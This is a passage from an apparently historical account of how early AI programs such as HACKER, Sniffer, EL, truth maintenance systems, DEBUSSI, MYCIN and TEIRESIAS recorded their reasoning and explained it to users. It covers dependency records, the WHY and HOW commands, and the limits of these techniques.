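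Goldstein and Miller give an example where only the second approach would work. A procedure draws a wishing well upright only if the drawing "turtle" starts out facing north. When a programmer runs it twice to draw two wells, the turtle is facing another way after the first, so the second comes out on its side. Every command runs without an error, so a debugger that waits for one has nothing to examine. A comparison with the description would show that the second well's roof is not horizontal, and the repair is to turn the turtle left by 90 degrees before drawing that well.

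A third difficulty arises when no order of the goals works. Suppose the user asks for the same tower, but C starts on top of A:

```
start:        goal:
              A
C             B
A   B         C
```

Sussman calls the reordered tower program correct, and it is if all the blocks start on the table. Here, it puts B on C straight away, which leaves a pile with B at the top and A at the bottom. To clear A, it then has to move C, which means taking B off C, and B on C is a protected condition. In the original order, the program moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off before it can lift B. A repair that only swaps the two goals would alternate between these failures.

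The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. The first move prepares for getting A on B, but the program has to make it before working on the other goal, getting B on C. HACKER would therefore have to split a goal into steps and interleave them with work on the other goal. This problem became known as the *Sussman anomaly*, and *Engineer on a Disk*, an online engineering text, attributes its fame to HACKER's failure to solve it. Whichever goal HACKER tries first, the stack accurately records the conflict and the purpose of every call, but HACKER has no repair that can use this information. Sussman worked next on EL, a program that recorded what each conclusion rested on and used that record to decide which assumption to withdraw.

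### Debugging tools for people, and Sniffer

Programmers had some of the same access to their own failed programs. Interlisp, a version of Lisp that many AI laboratories used in the 1970s, had a *break package* that suspended a program when a function hit an error, leaving its stack intact. The programmer could list the calls in progress, look up variables in their frames, correct a function and continue. The frames did not record the purpose of each call, so the programmer had to work it out.

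Some later researchers tried to automate more of that job for ordinary code. *Understanding Lisp Programs* (Rich and Shrobe, 1974) proposed to extend Sussman's work on annotation into a system that would answer questions about simple Lisp programs and detect bugs in them. *Sniffer* (Shapiro, 1981) described a system that dealt with errors in programs that had no purpose comments, and did so without waiting for an error signal. It combined a full record of the run with a set of small expert programs, each recognizing one narrow kind of bug.

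Shapiro demonstrated Sniffer on a simulation of a growing colony of bacteria in which cancer cells should have multiplied explosively but didn't. The program kept running and producing bad output until the user stopped it at moment 26,402 on Sniffer's clock. The stack at that point was of little use because the mistake had happened long before.

A part of Sniffer called the *time rover* had recorded every call, every return and every change to the program's data. It could also evaluate an expression as if the program were still at an earlier moment. The user looked at the queue of cells waiting to divide and found no cancer cells near the front, where they should have been. He searched back, found that the program had last processed a cancer cell at moment 720, and followed that cell forward. The program had chosen the right rule for it and, at moment 2,672, had called the function that should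 have put the new cells in the queue, but the call left the queue unchanged.

At this point the user asked Sniffer for help, giving the result he had expected (the new cell should be in the queue) and the part of the run to examine. Sniffer identified the function as a standard routine for inserting an item into a sorted list. The routine normally changes the list in place, but if the new item belongs at the front, it builds and returns a longer list and leaves the old one unchanged. The new cell belonged at the front because it was due to divide at time 12, ahead of cells due at 24. The calling function ignored the returned list, so the cell was lost.

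HACKER would have looked for a comment recording the purpose of the insertion. Sniffer inferred the purpose from the user's complaint and the shape of the code, so its report refers to the calling function's "apparent intent". Its account of the steps, including the contents of the queue and the branch the routine took, came from the trace. A programmer who had meant the function to do something else could reject the stated intent and still rely on the account of the steps.

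Sniffer's complete record grew for as long as the program ran, and by the end of the demonstration, looking up each piece of data took about half a second. Shapiro had put simplicity ahead of speed, and he suggested faster ways to store and search the trace. The experts limited what Sniffer could diagnose more than its speed did. If none of them recognized a bug, the user would have to find the evidence in the trace by hand.

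## EL and truth maintenance: recording what each belief rests on

Sniffer's user had to search thousands of moments for the few that mattered, because a log in time order puts unrelated steps side by side. A program can instead keep a support record for each conclusion that lists the facts and the rule behind it. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then go straight to what it depends on, however long ago the program reached it.

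EL, a program for analyzing electronic circuits, stores a support record with each fact it deduces. Most of the literature calls this record a *justification*. Gerald Sussman and Richard Stallman wrote EL and introduced it in *Heuristic Techniques in Computer Aided Circuit Analysis* (Sussman and Stallman, 1975) as "a new kind of circuit analysis program". In *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976), they describe it as a set of forward-chaining rules in a language called ARS. They call this style of analysis *propagation of constraints* and compare its "catch-as-catch-can flavor" to the way experts analyze circuits.

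### Two branches and a wrong guess

In an invented example circuit, a line at 10 volts feeds two branches, A and B. Each branch has a 1,000-ohm resistor followed by a diode, a component that lets current through in only one direction. Batteries keep the far end of branch A at 12 volts and the far end of branch B at 4 volts. In this simplified version, a conducting diode acts like a wire and a blocking diode acts like a gap. Neither diode's state is given, so the program starts by assuming that both conduct and calculates the remaining values from there.

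| No. | Fact | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The line is at 10 volts | given |
| 2 | Branch A ends at 12 volts | given |
| 3 | Branch B ends at 4 volts | given |
| 4 | Each resistor is 1,000 ohms | given |
| 5 | Diode A conducts | guess |
| 6 | Diode B conducts | guess |
| 7 | Between A's resistor and diode: 12 volts | 2 and 5, conducting-diode rule |
| 8 | Between B's resistor and diode: 4 volts | 3 and 6, conducting-diode rule |
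| 9 | Current in B: 6 milliamps | 1, 4 and 8, Ohm's law |
| 10 | Current in A: −2 milliamps | 1, 4 and 7, Ohm's law |
| 11 | Contradiction | 5 and 10, no backward current |

Ohm's law divides the voltage across a resistor by its resistance, so the current in B is (10 − 4) / 1,000 amps, or 6 milliamps. If a user asks where that figure came from, the program follows the numbers in the last column and prints a derivation:

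```
current in B is 6 milliamps           Ohm's law
├── the line is at 10 volts           given
├── each resistor is 1,000 ohms       given
└── 4 volts after B's resistor        conducting-diode rule
    ├── branch B ends at 4 volts      given
    └── diode B conducts              guess
```

The derivation leaves out branch A, although the program was working on both branches in the same run.

The program handles the contradiction in the same way. Fact 11 rests on 5 and 10, fact 10 rests on 1, 4 and 7, and fact 7 rests on 2 and 5. Fact 5 is the only guess among these, so the program withdraws it along with facts 7, 10 and 11, which depend on it. It then guesses that diode A blocks. No current flows in the branch, so the diode has 10 volts on one side and 12 on the other. That difference would push current backwards, which is the direction a diode blocks, so the new guess is consistent. The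 6 milliamp current in branch B stays in the database throughout.

A PLANNER program would have returned to its most recent guess, about diode B. It would have discarded the 6-milliamp result, tried B as a blocking diode, failed again, and only then changed its guess about A. It would then have had to work out the current in B again. Stallman and Sussman call their alternative *dependency-directed backtracking*.

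Users could read EL's support records to see how the rules applied to a problem. The program used the same records to determine which facts held under its current guesses and to narrow the search after a failure. This shared use is a good reason to believe the explanations, because a record that omitted a guess would give the user an incomplete derivation and could also cause EL to withdraw the wrong guess and fail to solve the circuit.

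### What the records save

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, measures the savings on a deliberately artificial puzzle. Three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, can each be 0 or 1, and the program has to compute a very large factorial from each. The result for *y* must differ from the results for *x* and *z*. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 of these slow computations. Ordinary backtracking takes 14. With dependency records the program needs only six, one for each value of each variable, because it can reuse any result whose assumptions come back into force.

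When *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 contradict each other, the program also stores the pair as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that can't all hold, and avoids the pair from then on, whatever the value of *z*. All three methods find the same two solutions, so the records change only the amount of work. SAT solvers, which look for values that make a large logical formula true, use a similar technique today. They analyze each conflict and skip back over choices that didn't contribute to it.

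### Doyle's system: beliefs that are IN or OUT

In 1979 Jon Doyle, a doctoral student of Sussman's, published a *truth maintenance system* that any reasoning program could use. A separate *problem solver* contains the knowledge of the subject, such as circuits or greenhouses, and makes the inferences. The truth maintenance system records those inferences and works out what the program should currently believe.

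Each possible belief is a *node*, which is IN if the program believes it and OUT if it doesn't. The program may have no valid reason to believe either a node or its opposite, so an OUT node isn't necessarily false.

A support record in this system has an *in-list* and an *out-list*. It is valid when every node on its in-list is IN and every node on its out-list is OUT, and a node is IN if it has a valid support record. The out-list lets the program believe something unless there is evidence against it. For example, the greenhouse controller might trust its thermometer unless it learns of a fault. Suppose it runs with such a system on the cold, clear, dry night, and this time both frost rules, R2 and R3, fire:

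| Node | Support records | At first | After a fault report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer is faulty | none, until the report | OUT | IN |
| Thermometer works | out-list: thermometer is faulty | IN | OUT |
| Temperature is under 3 | in-list: reading of 2, thermometer works | IN | OUT |
| Frost risk | R2: temperature is under 3; R3: clear sky, dry air | IN, through R2 | IN, through R3 |
| Heater on | in-list: frost risk | IN | IN |

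The fault report invalidates the support for "thermometer works", and the change spreads down the table as far as the frost risk. The frost risk node has a second valid record, so it stays IN and the heater stays on. On a cloudy night, the frost risk and heater nodes would both have gone OUT.

The system also requires *well-founded support*, which rules out beliefs that support each other in a circle. Suppose someone adds a rule that if the heater is on, there must be a frost risk. On the cloudy night, once the thermometer has failed, the heater and frost-risk beliefs would have only each other as support. Each record would be valid if both nodes were IN, but the system puts both OUT because their support is circular.

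To resolve a contradiction, Doyle's system searches the support records for the assumptions behind it, which are the nodes whose current support has a non-empty out-list. It picks one as the culprit and creates a support record for a node on the culprit's out-list. This brings that node IN and puts the culprit OUT. In the circuit, "diode A conducts" would have "diode A blocks" on its out-list, so the system would bring "diode A blocks" IN. If the contradiction had also depended on diode B, the new record would have "diode B conducts" on its in-list, and "diode A blocks" would stay IN only as long as "diode B conducts" did.

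This gives the program a quick form of the counterfactual test, because it can withdraw an assumption and see which nodes go OUT without running all its rules again. But the test covers only inferences that the problem solver has already made. If the greenhouse controller had stopped after R2, the frost risk would have had only one support record, and the fault report would have put the heater OUT. A full rerun would have gone on to R3 and turned the heater on.

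Users can also get an incomplete answer when both rules have fired. A node may have several valid support records, but Doyle's system selects one as its *current support*. A program that answers "why is there a frost risk?" from the current support will cite the cold and leave out the clear sky, although either would have been enough.

### De Kleer's system: every sufficient set of assumptions

Johan de Kleer's work on diagnosing faulty circuits required considering several alternatives at once. His program LOCAL predicted a circuit's behavior from measurements and the initial assumption that every component worked. When two predictions conflicted, at least one of the components assumed to work in making them was faulty. To choose the next measurement, the program had to compare the conflicting predictions and the assumptions behind each. Doyle's system allows only one consistent set of beliefs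 at a time, so it must mark one side of a conflict OUT before continuing. It also has no direct way to return to an earlier set of beliefs.

De Kleer's *assumption-based* system keeps the support records, which give each node's immediate grounds, and adds a *label* to each node. The label lists the sets of assumptions from which the node ultimately follows, leaving out any set that is contradictory or larger than necessary.

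In de Kleer's worked example there are five assumptions, A to E, and the system already knows that A, B and E can't all hold. Two nodes have these labels:

- *x* + *y* = 1 follows from {A, B} or from {B, C, D}.
- *x* = 1 follows from {A, C} or from {D, E}.

The problem solver now infers from these that *y* = 0. To find the label for this conclusion, the system combines each set for the first equation with each set for the second:

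| From *x* + *y* = 1 | From *x* = 1 | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, C | A, B, C | keep |
| A, B | D, E | A, B, D, E | drop, because A, B and E conflict |
| B, C, D | A, C | A, B, C, D | drop, because A, B and C are enough |
| B, C, D | D, E | B, C, D, E | keep |

So *y* = 0 has two minimal bases, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. Both contain B and C, so the program has no grounds for *y* = 0 without them, but it can replace A with D and E. No consistent state contains both bases, because together they include A, B and E, which cannot all hold together. Doyle's system could therefore show only one basis at a time, and a log of a run that kept to one consistent set of assumptions would have the same limit.

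To test whether *y* = 0 holds under another set of assumptions, the system checks whether that set contains either basis. It stores each set as a string of bits, with one position per assumption, so the check is fast. The labels are complete only for the inferences made so far. If the problem solver later found a way to derive *y* = 0 from E alone, the system would add {E} to the label and drop {B, C, D, E}.

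With *n* assumptions there are 2^*n* possible sets, or 32 in this example. De Kleer says the system is practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it never lists all the sets and most conflicts involve only a few assumptions. He argues that only a cleverly constructed problem would force it to consider every set. But labels can grow exponentially even when the system doesn't consider every set. Suppose a conclusion needs ten facts, and each fact follows from either of two assumptions unrelated to the others. Describing this takes only 21 support records, but the conclusion's label contains 2^10, or 1,024, minimal sets. With twenty such facts, it contains more than a million. Later researchers found that labels tended to grow this way on complex problems, and designed a version of the system that compresses them.

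Even a moderately long label is a poor explanation for a person, who may want one good reason rather than many sufficient ones. De Kleer's system also suits only some jobs. He says it is built to find all the solutions to a problem, and that when one is enough, stopping it from finding the rest takes extra effort.

### What a support record leaves out

A support record gives the grounds for a belief but not the program's strategy. Fact 9 in the circuit rests on Ohm's law and three other facts, but its derivation doesn't explain why the program worked on branch B or guessed that the diode conducted. De Kleer separated the two deliberately, because he thought the problem solver should choose what to explore and the truth maintenance system should only record the state of the search. *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) addressed that choice by proposing a program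 that would reason about which inferences to make.

Dependence records also omit some of what a time-ordered log contains. De Kleer points out that his labels are the same whatever order the assumptions and support records arrive in. That is convenient for reasoning, but in the greenhouse the order of the sensor reports decided which rule fired first. Rules that the program tried without success leave no support record, since they produced nothing to support. MYCIN's history tree, by contrast, recorded each failed rule and why it failed.

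The system also does not check its premises. Suppose the battery on branch A is really at 8 volts and somebody typed 12. The diode would then conduct 2 milliamps forwards, and the program's first guess would be right. The program would still withdraw the guess, because fact 5, unlike fact 2, is not a given. Its derivation would correctly show that the contradiction rested on both facts, so an engineer who read it could notice the wrong voltage. The program could withdraw the voltage instead only if its designer had entered it as an assumption.

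Doyle's and de Kleer's systems treat each statement as a symbol with no internal structure, and they check neither the premises nor the inferences that the problem solver reports. Like the greenhouse controller, they would accept an unsound rule, such as one that infers frost from the day being Tuesday.

### DEBUSSI: treating a program's parts as assumptions

Kuper (1989), in *Dependency-Directed Localization of Software Bugs*, applied these methods to faulty programs. His system, DEBUSSI, starts from a case where a program produces the wrong output. A truth maintenance system inside DEBUSSI records the conflict between the actual and correct output as a contradiction. DEBUSSI then follows the dependencies back to the premises behind the contradiction, which give a list of suspect function calls. These can include calls that have already returned, whereas HACKER looked for the cause of an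 error in the calls still on the stack.

One of Kuper's examples is a function that moves a job to the back of a queue. Given Job 15 and a queue of Jobs 15 and 18, it wrongly returns a queue with only Job 15. The function tests whether the queue is empty. If so, it makes a new queue for the job. Otherwise, it deletes the job from the queue and adds it again at the end. DEBUSSI starts with the test, the deletion and the addition as suspects.

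DEBUSSI checks the test by working out what would have happened if it had gone the other way, which Kuper calls *split analysis*. The function would have made a new queue for Job 15, and Job 18 would still be missing. Since changing the test's result doesn't remove the error, DEBUSSI rules out the test as the cause. This counterfactual check covers a single branch of the program and depends on there being only one fault. If two parts of a program can each cause the same wrong output, fixing only one won't correct it, and Kuper treats multiple bugs as a separate problem.

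To choose between the remaining suspects, DEBUSSI needs information from the user about what they were supposed to do. It shows that the deletion received Job 15 and the queue of two jobs and returned an empty queue, then prompts the user to say whether the program called the deletion correctly and whether the result was right. The call was correct, but Job 18 should have been left in the queue, so the fault is in the deletion. If the user wrote that function, DEBUSSI can expand its code and repeat the process inside it.

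Each answer gives DEBUSSI more information about the program's purpose, which it doesn't need in advance. Sniffer could recognize only the kinds of bug its experts covered, whereas DEBUSSI needs no such experts as long as the user can tell a right value from a wrong one. Sometimes DEBUSSI rules out every suspect inside a function and can conclude only that the fault is somewhere in that function. This typically happens when the individual calls work properly but the code connects them wrongly, for example by passing arguments in the wrong order.

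Kuper's version also had practical limits. It handled only programs without *side effects*, whose functions return values and don't change stored data. It couldn't have handled the bacteria simulation that Sniffer debugged, because that program changed its queue in place. Someone also had to translate each program by hand into a form DEBUSSI could analyze, although Kuper says the technology to automate this existed. And DEBUSSI couldn't find a bug until a test case or specification exposed it, because without a contradiction it had no dependencies to trace.

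## MYCIN and TEIRESIAS: the WHY and HOW commands

The users of MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, were doctors. Most of them knew no programming, unlike the programmers who answered DEBUSSI's questions and could judge whether a function had returned the right value. MYCIN asked the doctors a series of questions about the patient, the cultures and the organisms. A doctor who couldn't see the point of a question could type WHY instead of answering, and the program would reply in English from its rules and its record of the session.

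### Where the questions come from

Every MYCIN consultation begins with RULE092, which Shortliffe gives in *Details of the Consultation System*. Under this rule, if an organism requires treatment and MYCIN has also considered organisms that no culture has revealed, it lists the possible drugs and picks the best. To test the first condition, MYCIN looks for rules about which organisms require treatment. Those rules depend on whether an organism is causing significant disease, and one way to determine that depends on where the culture came from. MYCIN has no rule for working out the site, so it asks the doctor.

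This is backward chaining, as in the greenhouse example, with one refinement. If a laboratory would normally supply a fact, such as the identity of an organism, MYCIN asks for it first and tries its rules only if the doctor doesn't know. If the fact calls for judgment, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, MYCIN tries its rules first. MYCIN nearly always asks a question because it is testing one condition of a particular rule, so printing that rule partly explains the question.

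MYCIN stores a *certainty factor* with each value. The scale runs from −1, for a hypothesis that the evidence has effectively disproved, to 1, for one that is known to be correct. Rules have certainty factors too, which come from the experts who supplied them. Suppose a rule says, with a factor of 0.8, that a gram-negative, rod-shaped, aerobic organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. (The gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups.) If the three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN calculates as follows:

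1. It takes the lowest of the three, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise.
2. It multiplies this by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
3. It combines the result with any earlier evidence for the same conclusion. If the earlier evidence has certainty *X* and the new evidence *Y*, the total is *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*). An earlier 0.3 would rise to 0.3 + 0.48 × 0.7, or about 0.64.

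A condition of this kind counts as true only if its certainty is above 0.2, a threshold that the team chose by experiment.

MYCIN's rules are in Lisp, but the program can print them in English. Scott and colleagues explain that the rules use a library of only 60 primitive functions. Each function has a template, and the program fills the template's blanks with phrases for the function's arguments. The condition `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` becomes "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg". A new rule built from these primitives needs no English text of its own. The explanation routines also use the templates to search the rules. The template for CONCLUDE, the function that adds a conclusion, shows which argument holds the value, so a routine can find rules about the bacterium *Neisseria* by checking that argument in each rule.

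### From RULE to WHY

MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter on the project. Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in Lisp. At their weekly meetings, the researchers saw that an English version of the rule would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a doctor, so they wrote routines to translate it. The translated rule was the only explanation MYCIN could give when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

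An essay from the same year by Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, greatly influenced the MYCIN team. Gorry argued that a program must identify the steps and facts in a deduction so that an expert can correct them. As Shortliffe notes, the RULE command could explain only the current rule. Randall Davis replaced it with WHY, which a user could repeat to see the reason behind each reason, and added HOW, which traces the reasoning in the opposite direction. A later survey of physicians supported the team's guess that doctors would want such explanations.

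### Up and down the history tree

Both commands use the history tree, which has a node for every goal. Scott and colleagues print part of one for an organism that MYCIN calls ORGANISM-1:

```
identity of the organism        asked: question 7
│                               rules: RULE009 failed at clause 1
│                                      ...
│                                      RULE003 succeeded
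├── gram stain                  asked: question 11
│                               rules: none
└── category                    rules: RULE037 succeeded
    │                                  ...
    └── acquired in hospital?   asked: question 15
                                rules: none
```

MYCIN asked the doctor for the organism's identity in question 7 and then tried its rules. RULE009 failed at its first condition, or *clause*. RULE003 required the organism's category, so the category became a new goal with its own node underneath. RULE037 could supply the category, but it depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN has no rules for determining that, so the lowest node holds only the number of a question.

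The entry for RULE009 looks wrong. The rule requires an organism that is gram-negative (clause 1) and a coccus, or round (clause 2). In the dialogue printed with the tree, which has matching question numbers, the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, so clause 2 should be the one that failed. Somebody probably drew this tree by hand. In a real session, the code that tests the rules produces the entries, which is the main reason to trust them.

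When MYCIN asks question 15, it is at the lowest node and still testing RULE037. If the doctor types WHY, the program goes up one level and prints the goal there, with the rule that links that goal to the current node. It first restates the question, because "why" could mean several things, and then prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, RULE037 provides strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae.

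A second WHY goes up another level. MYCIN is determining the category in order to identify the organism, using RULE003. The culture came from a sterile source, so there is strong evidence (0.9) for each member of the category that matches the organism in its need for oxygen and its pattern of growth.

The program numbers the statements in its answers, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it concluded that the organism is facultative. It replies that RULE027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. If the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the program answers "You said so" and refers to question 11.

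SHRDLU would have answered each "why" with only the next goal, but MYCIN also prints the rule, a medical claim that the doctor can dispute. WHY needs only the goals that are still open, which a call stack would contain, but HOW often concerns goals that the program has already finished with, so it needs the history tree.

The record can also show how evidence built up. In another example, the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised the total to 0.74. MYCIN prints only the running totals, but a reader can work out what each rule contributed by running the combining formula backwards:

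| Source | Running total | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| RULE021 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| RULE084 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| RULE003 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

RULE003 was the strongest single piece of evidence, not the doctor's suggestion. Without it, the total would have stayed at 0.55, assuming its removal didn't affect any other rule.

### Explaining what did not happen

Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, including some about conclusions the program never reached. MYCIN had a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 patterns for sorting questions into types. Each type had its own routine for finding an answer.

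If the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1, the routine finds every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, looks each one up in the history tree, and reports what kept it from applying. Here the only such rule is RULE033, whose second clause requires a coccus. MYCIN had already established that the organism was not a coccus, so it never tried the rule. If the doctor then asks why the organism can't be a coccus, MYCIN replies that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

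A rule can go unused for other reasons, and MYCIN can distinguish them. It did not use RULE178 to determine whether a culture came from a sterile source because it had already established the answer with certainty. It never asked for a blood count because the only rule that needed one helps determine whether an organism is a contaminant, and that question never came up. It did not use RULE112 because the rule would have created a loop, which MYCIN can print in full, from the organism's identity to an earlier organism, then to its need for oxygen, its category, and back to its identity.

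These answers are weaker as counterfactuals because MYCIN stops testing a rule at the first false clause. The record may therefore show only one false clause when there were several, and changing that one fact would not necessarily have made the rule succeed.

### TEIRESIAS and the choice of a framework

TEIRESIAS extended WHY and HOW into tools for experts who wanted to correct MYCIN's rules. Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes TEIRESIAS as a program that helps a human expert transfer knowledge to a system through a dialogue in restricted English. The expert first uses the explanation commands to find out what is wrong with the existing rules.

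In *Explanation*, Davis ranked accuracy above comprehensibility, which mattered because WHY let users see parts of MYCIN that its designers hadn't meant to display. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation come from a start-up procedure with its own mechanisms. A doctor who explores it can run into what Davis calls "perplexing operations", which he chose to leave in the explanations.

MYCIN also asks certain standard questions as soon as a new culture or organism comes up, whether or not a rule needs the answers yet. Doctors expect to give these facts first. If the user types WHY when asked for the site of a culture, for example, TEIRESIAS replies that the site is one of two standard facts about any culture, rather than inventing a rule to justify the question. It then counts the rules that use the site and describes it as "very important" for identifying an organism, because many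 identity rules mention it.

Davis sets out the design in four steps:

1. Choose the smallest event that the program will explain. For MYCIN this is an attempt to use one rule.
2. Add code to the program that records every such event.
3. Choose a framework for understanding the record. Davis used the AND/OR goal tree.
4. Write a program that interprets the record within that framework, so that WHY means going up the tree and HOW means going down.

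The choices in steps 1 and 3 also limit what users can ask. Anything the program does without trying a rule leaves no entry in the record, and users have no command for a question that doesn't correspond to a move in the tree.

TEIRESIAS extended HOW to cover rules that MYCIN has yet to try as well as those it has already used. If a user asks how MYCIN is deciding which organisms to treat, TEIRESIAS lists the rule in use, a rule that has already contributed, and one that MYCIN will try later. It omits rules that the patient's data have already excluded. TEIRESIAS builds this list from the trace and its own simulation of MYCIN's search, so the rule listed for later is a prediction.

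### A dial for the level of detail

Repeating WHY can produce tedious answers. Under RULE140, for example, an organism that is gram-positive and a rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. Davis wanted the explanation to skip such steps. He measured the information in a rule as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A definition has a CF of 1.0, so its information is zero, and less certain rules have higher values.

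In his example, MYCIN asks whether the laboratory found a significant number of organisms. Three rules link this question to the goal of deciding which organisms to treat. With natural logarithms, their values are:

| Rule | What it helps to determine | CF | −log(CF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULE054 | whether the organism is causing significant disease | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| RULE021 | where in the body the infection is | 1.0 | 0 |
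| RULE095 | which organisms to treat | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Total | | | 0.211 |

TEIRESIAS rescales distances so that the question is 10 units from the top of the tree, which means the base of the logarithm makes no difference. On this scale each of the 0.9 rules counts for about 2 units and RULE021 adds nothing. Davis says that these three steps cover roughly two-fifths of the distance, so a user who types WHY 4 gets a single answer, that MYCIN needs the number of organisms to decide which ones to treat. If the answer skips too much, the EXPLAIN command fills in the missing steps.

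Davis called the measure "clearly imperfect". Certainty factors are not probabilities, so the formula has no formal justification. It also does not account for what the user knows, so two rules with the same factor get the same value, even though a doctor who has seen only one of them will learn more from the other. He defended the measure as a useful way to ask for more or less detail than before.

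His own examples suggest a further problem. Under RULE162, it is definite (1.0) that treatment should cover *Bacteroides* when bacteria from the gut have entered the blood of a patient with weakened defenses. This is medical advice, not a definition, but the formula scores it as containing no information. A rule with a certainty factor of 0.2 scores about fifteen times as high as one with 0.9. The formula measures how doubtful a rule is, which is only loosely related to whether a user needs to see it.

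### Using the trace to find a missing rule

Davis demonstrated TEIRESIAS on a bug he had planted by removing a rule. The patient is a 34-year-old man with a blood infection caught outside hospital, and the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod. MYCIN suggests *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* shouldn't be there and that two other bacteria are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with *Pseudomonas* because, in Davis's experience, a wrongly included answer often comes from a bug that causes several problems.

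The expert uses HOW to follow the conclusion back:

```
Pseudomonas (0.3)               RULE184 succeeded
└── category is not known       no rule succeeded
    ├── RULE050                 failed: infection not acquired in hospital
    └── RULE116                 failed: five of its six clauses did not hold
```

RULE184 had worked as written. It applies when the category is unknown, and the category was unknown because RULE050 and RULE116 had both failed. The expert thought both rules should have failed, so another rule should have supplied the category. TEIRESIAS shows failed rules only during debugging. The expert needed to see them here because the mistake came from something MYCIN did not conclude.

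The trace narrowed a wrong diagnosis to the question of what should have established this organism's category. The expert answered that from medical knowledge, since a missing rule leaves no entry in the trace. RULE037, as it reads in the hospital dialogue, would have established the category, because this patient meets all four of its conditions. It doesn't appear among the rules that failed, so it may be the one Davis removed.

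*Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a companion chapter, replays the session with TEIRESIAS in control. TEIRESIAS asks whether RULE184 is correct, whether its premise should have failed, and which clause should have been false. It also marks the clause that stopped each failed rule. For RULE116 it marks only the second clause, that the gram stain is not known, but the next four clauses were also false, so an expert who changed only the marked clause would not have made the rule succeed.

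The expert then types a new rule, RULE383: if the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the culture came from a sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS interprets the text word by word and turns each condition into two, which the expert has to correct. It also finds that most rules that mention the site and the infection also mention the organism's point of entry, and offers to add the point of entry for this patient, the digestive tract. This suggestion comes from a pattern in the existing rules and the patient's data, so the expert has to judge whether it makes medical sense, and accepts it.

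Before saving the rule, TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for a reason, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes come across old rules that seemed to make little sense. The expert writes that the system had not concluded the category when it could have, which let RULE184 go wrong. This note explains why the knowledge base needed another rule, but not why an infection that entered through the gut points to these bacteria.

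Finally, TEIRESIAS runs a counterfactual test. It repeats the consultation with the doctor's saved answers, so the new rule is the only change. If *Pseudomonas* disappears from the results, it was there because the rule was missing. Davis considered calculating the effect of a new rule without a rerun, but found that this would rarely take less work.

The session is good evidence that the commands can lead an expert from a wrong answer to its source, but weaker evidence that experts could find faults nobody had planted. This is because Davis knew that exactly one rule was missing, and the chain from the wrong answer to the missing rule was only two steps long.

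### Davis's list of limits

In *Explanation*, Davis wrote that the facility couldn't explain the Lisp code for choosing drugs, which lay outside the rules. He considered this the most serious gap. Shortliffe describes an early version of that code. It treated two drugs as almost equal if the chances of the organism being sensitive to them were within 0.05 of each other. It then chose between them by checking first whether the patient was already taking one, then how the experts had ranked them for effectiveness. For *Pseudomonas*, three drugs tied at 0.96, so a doctor who asked why MYCIN had chosen one of them would have needed an explanation of this code. William Clancey, another member of the team, worked on moving the procedure into rules so that the explanation routines could explain it.

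Some clauses controlled the search. One expert said that he would ask about a certain kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*. Shortliffe's team therefore wrote RULE040 to check first whether the organism may be *Pseudomonas*, then ask about the lesions, and then conclude that it probably is *Pseudomonas*. In English, the rule reads as if the suspicion were evidence for itself. The team also used the order of clauses to steer the search. They usually put the most widely used facts first, so that a rule would fail early and spare the doctor unnecessary questions. Nothing marked which clauses or orderings were there to control the search.

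TEIRESIAS couldn't answer "why are you asking that *now*?", and the true answer would often have been disappointing. Shortliffe says the rules for each fact were listed in arbitrary order, which made the order of the questions somewhat arbitrary too. Doctors found this annoying, so MYCIN asked its standard questions first. When the order was arbitrary, the program had no strategy to report, and any explanation that gave one would have been false.

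A user might also want to know why a rule is true. One of Davis's examples is a rule that a gram-negative, facultative rod caught in hospital may be *Pseudomonas*. The rule holds because some bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN did not represent that fact. Davis accepted that a program has to stop explaining somewhere, since a user can always ask why again, but thought it should be able to answer at least once. Clancey later made these missing reasons central to his analysis of MYCIN's rules.

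TEIRESIAS also could not read the program that applied the rules. Its programmers had built their knowledge of MYCIN's search into the explanation code, so almost any change to the search meant rewriting that code by hand. If they forgot, the trace would still be accurate, but the explanations based on it might be wrong. Davis proposed giving the explainer a separate description of the search to read. He doubted that the source code would be suitable, because it contains too much detail and too little about purpose. For example, the Lisp function CAR returns the first element of a list, but inside a loop a programmer may use it to mean the *next* element.

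Davis also questioned his initial assumption that replaying a program's steps explains its result. He expected this to work for rules but not for numerical programs, since listing the arithmetic used to analyze an electrical network would teach little physics. People often explain a solution differently from the way they found it. A program that did the same could give clearer explanations, but it would have to base them on something other than the trace.

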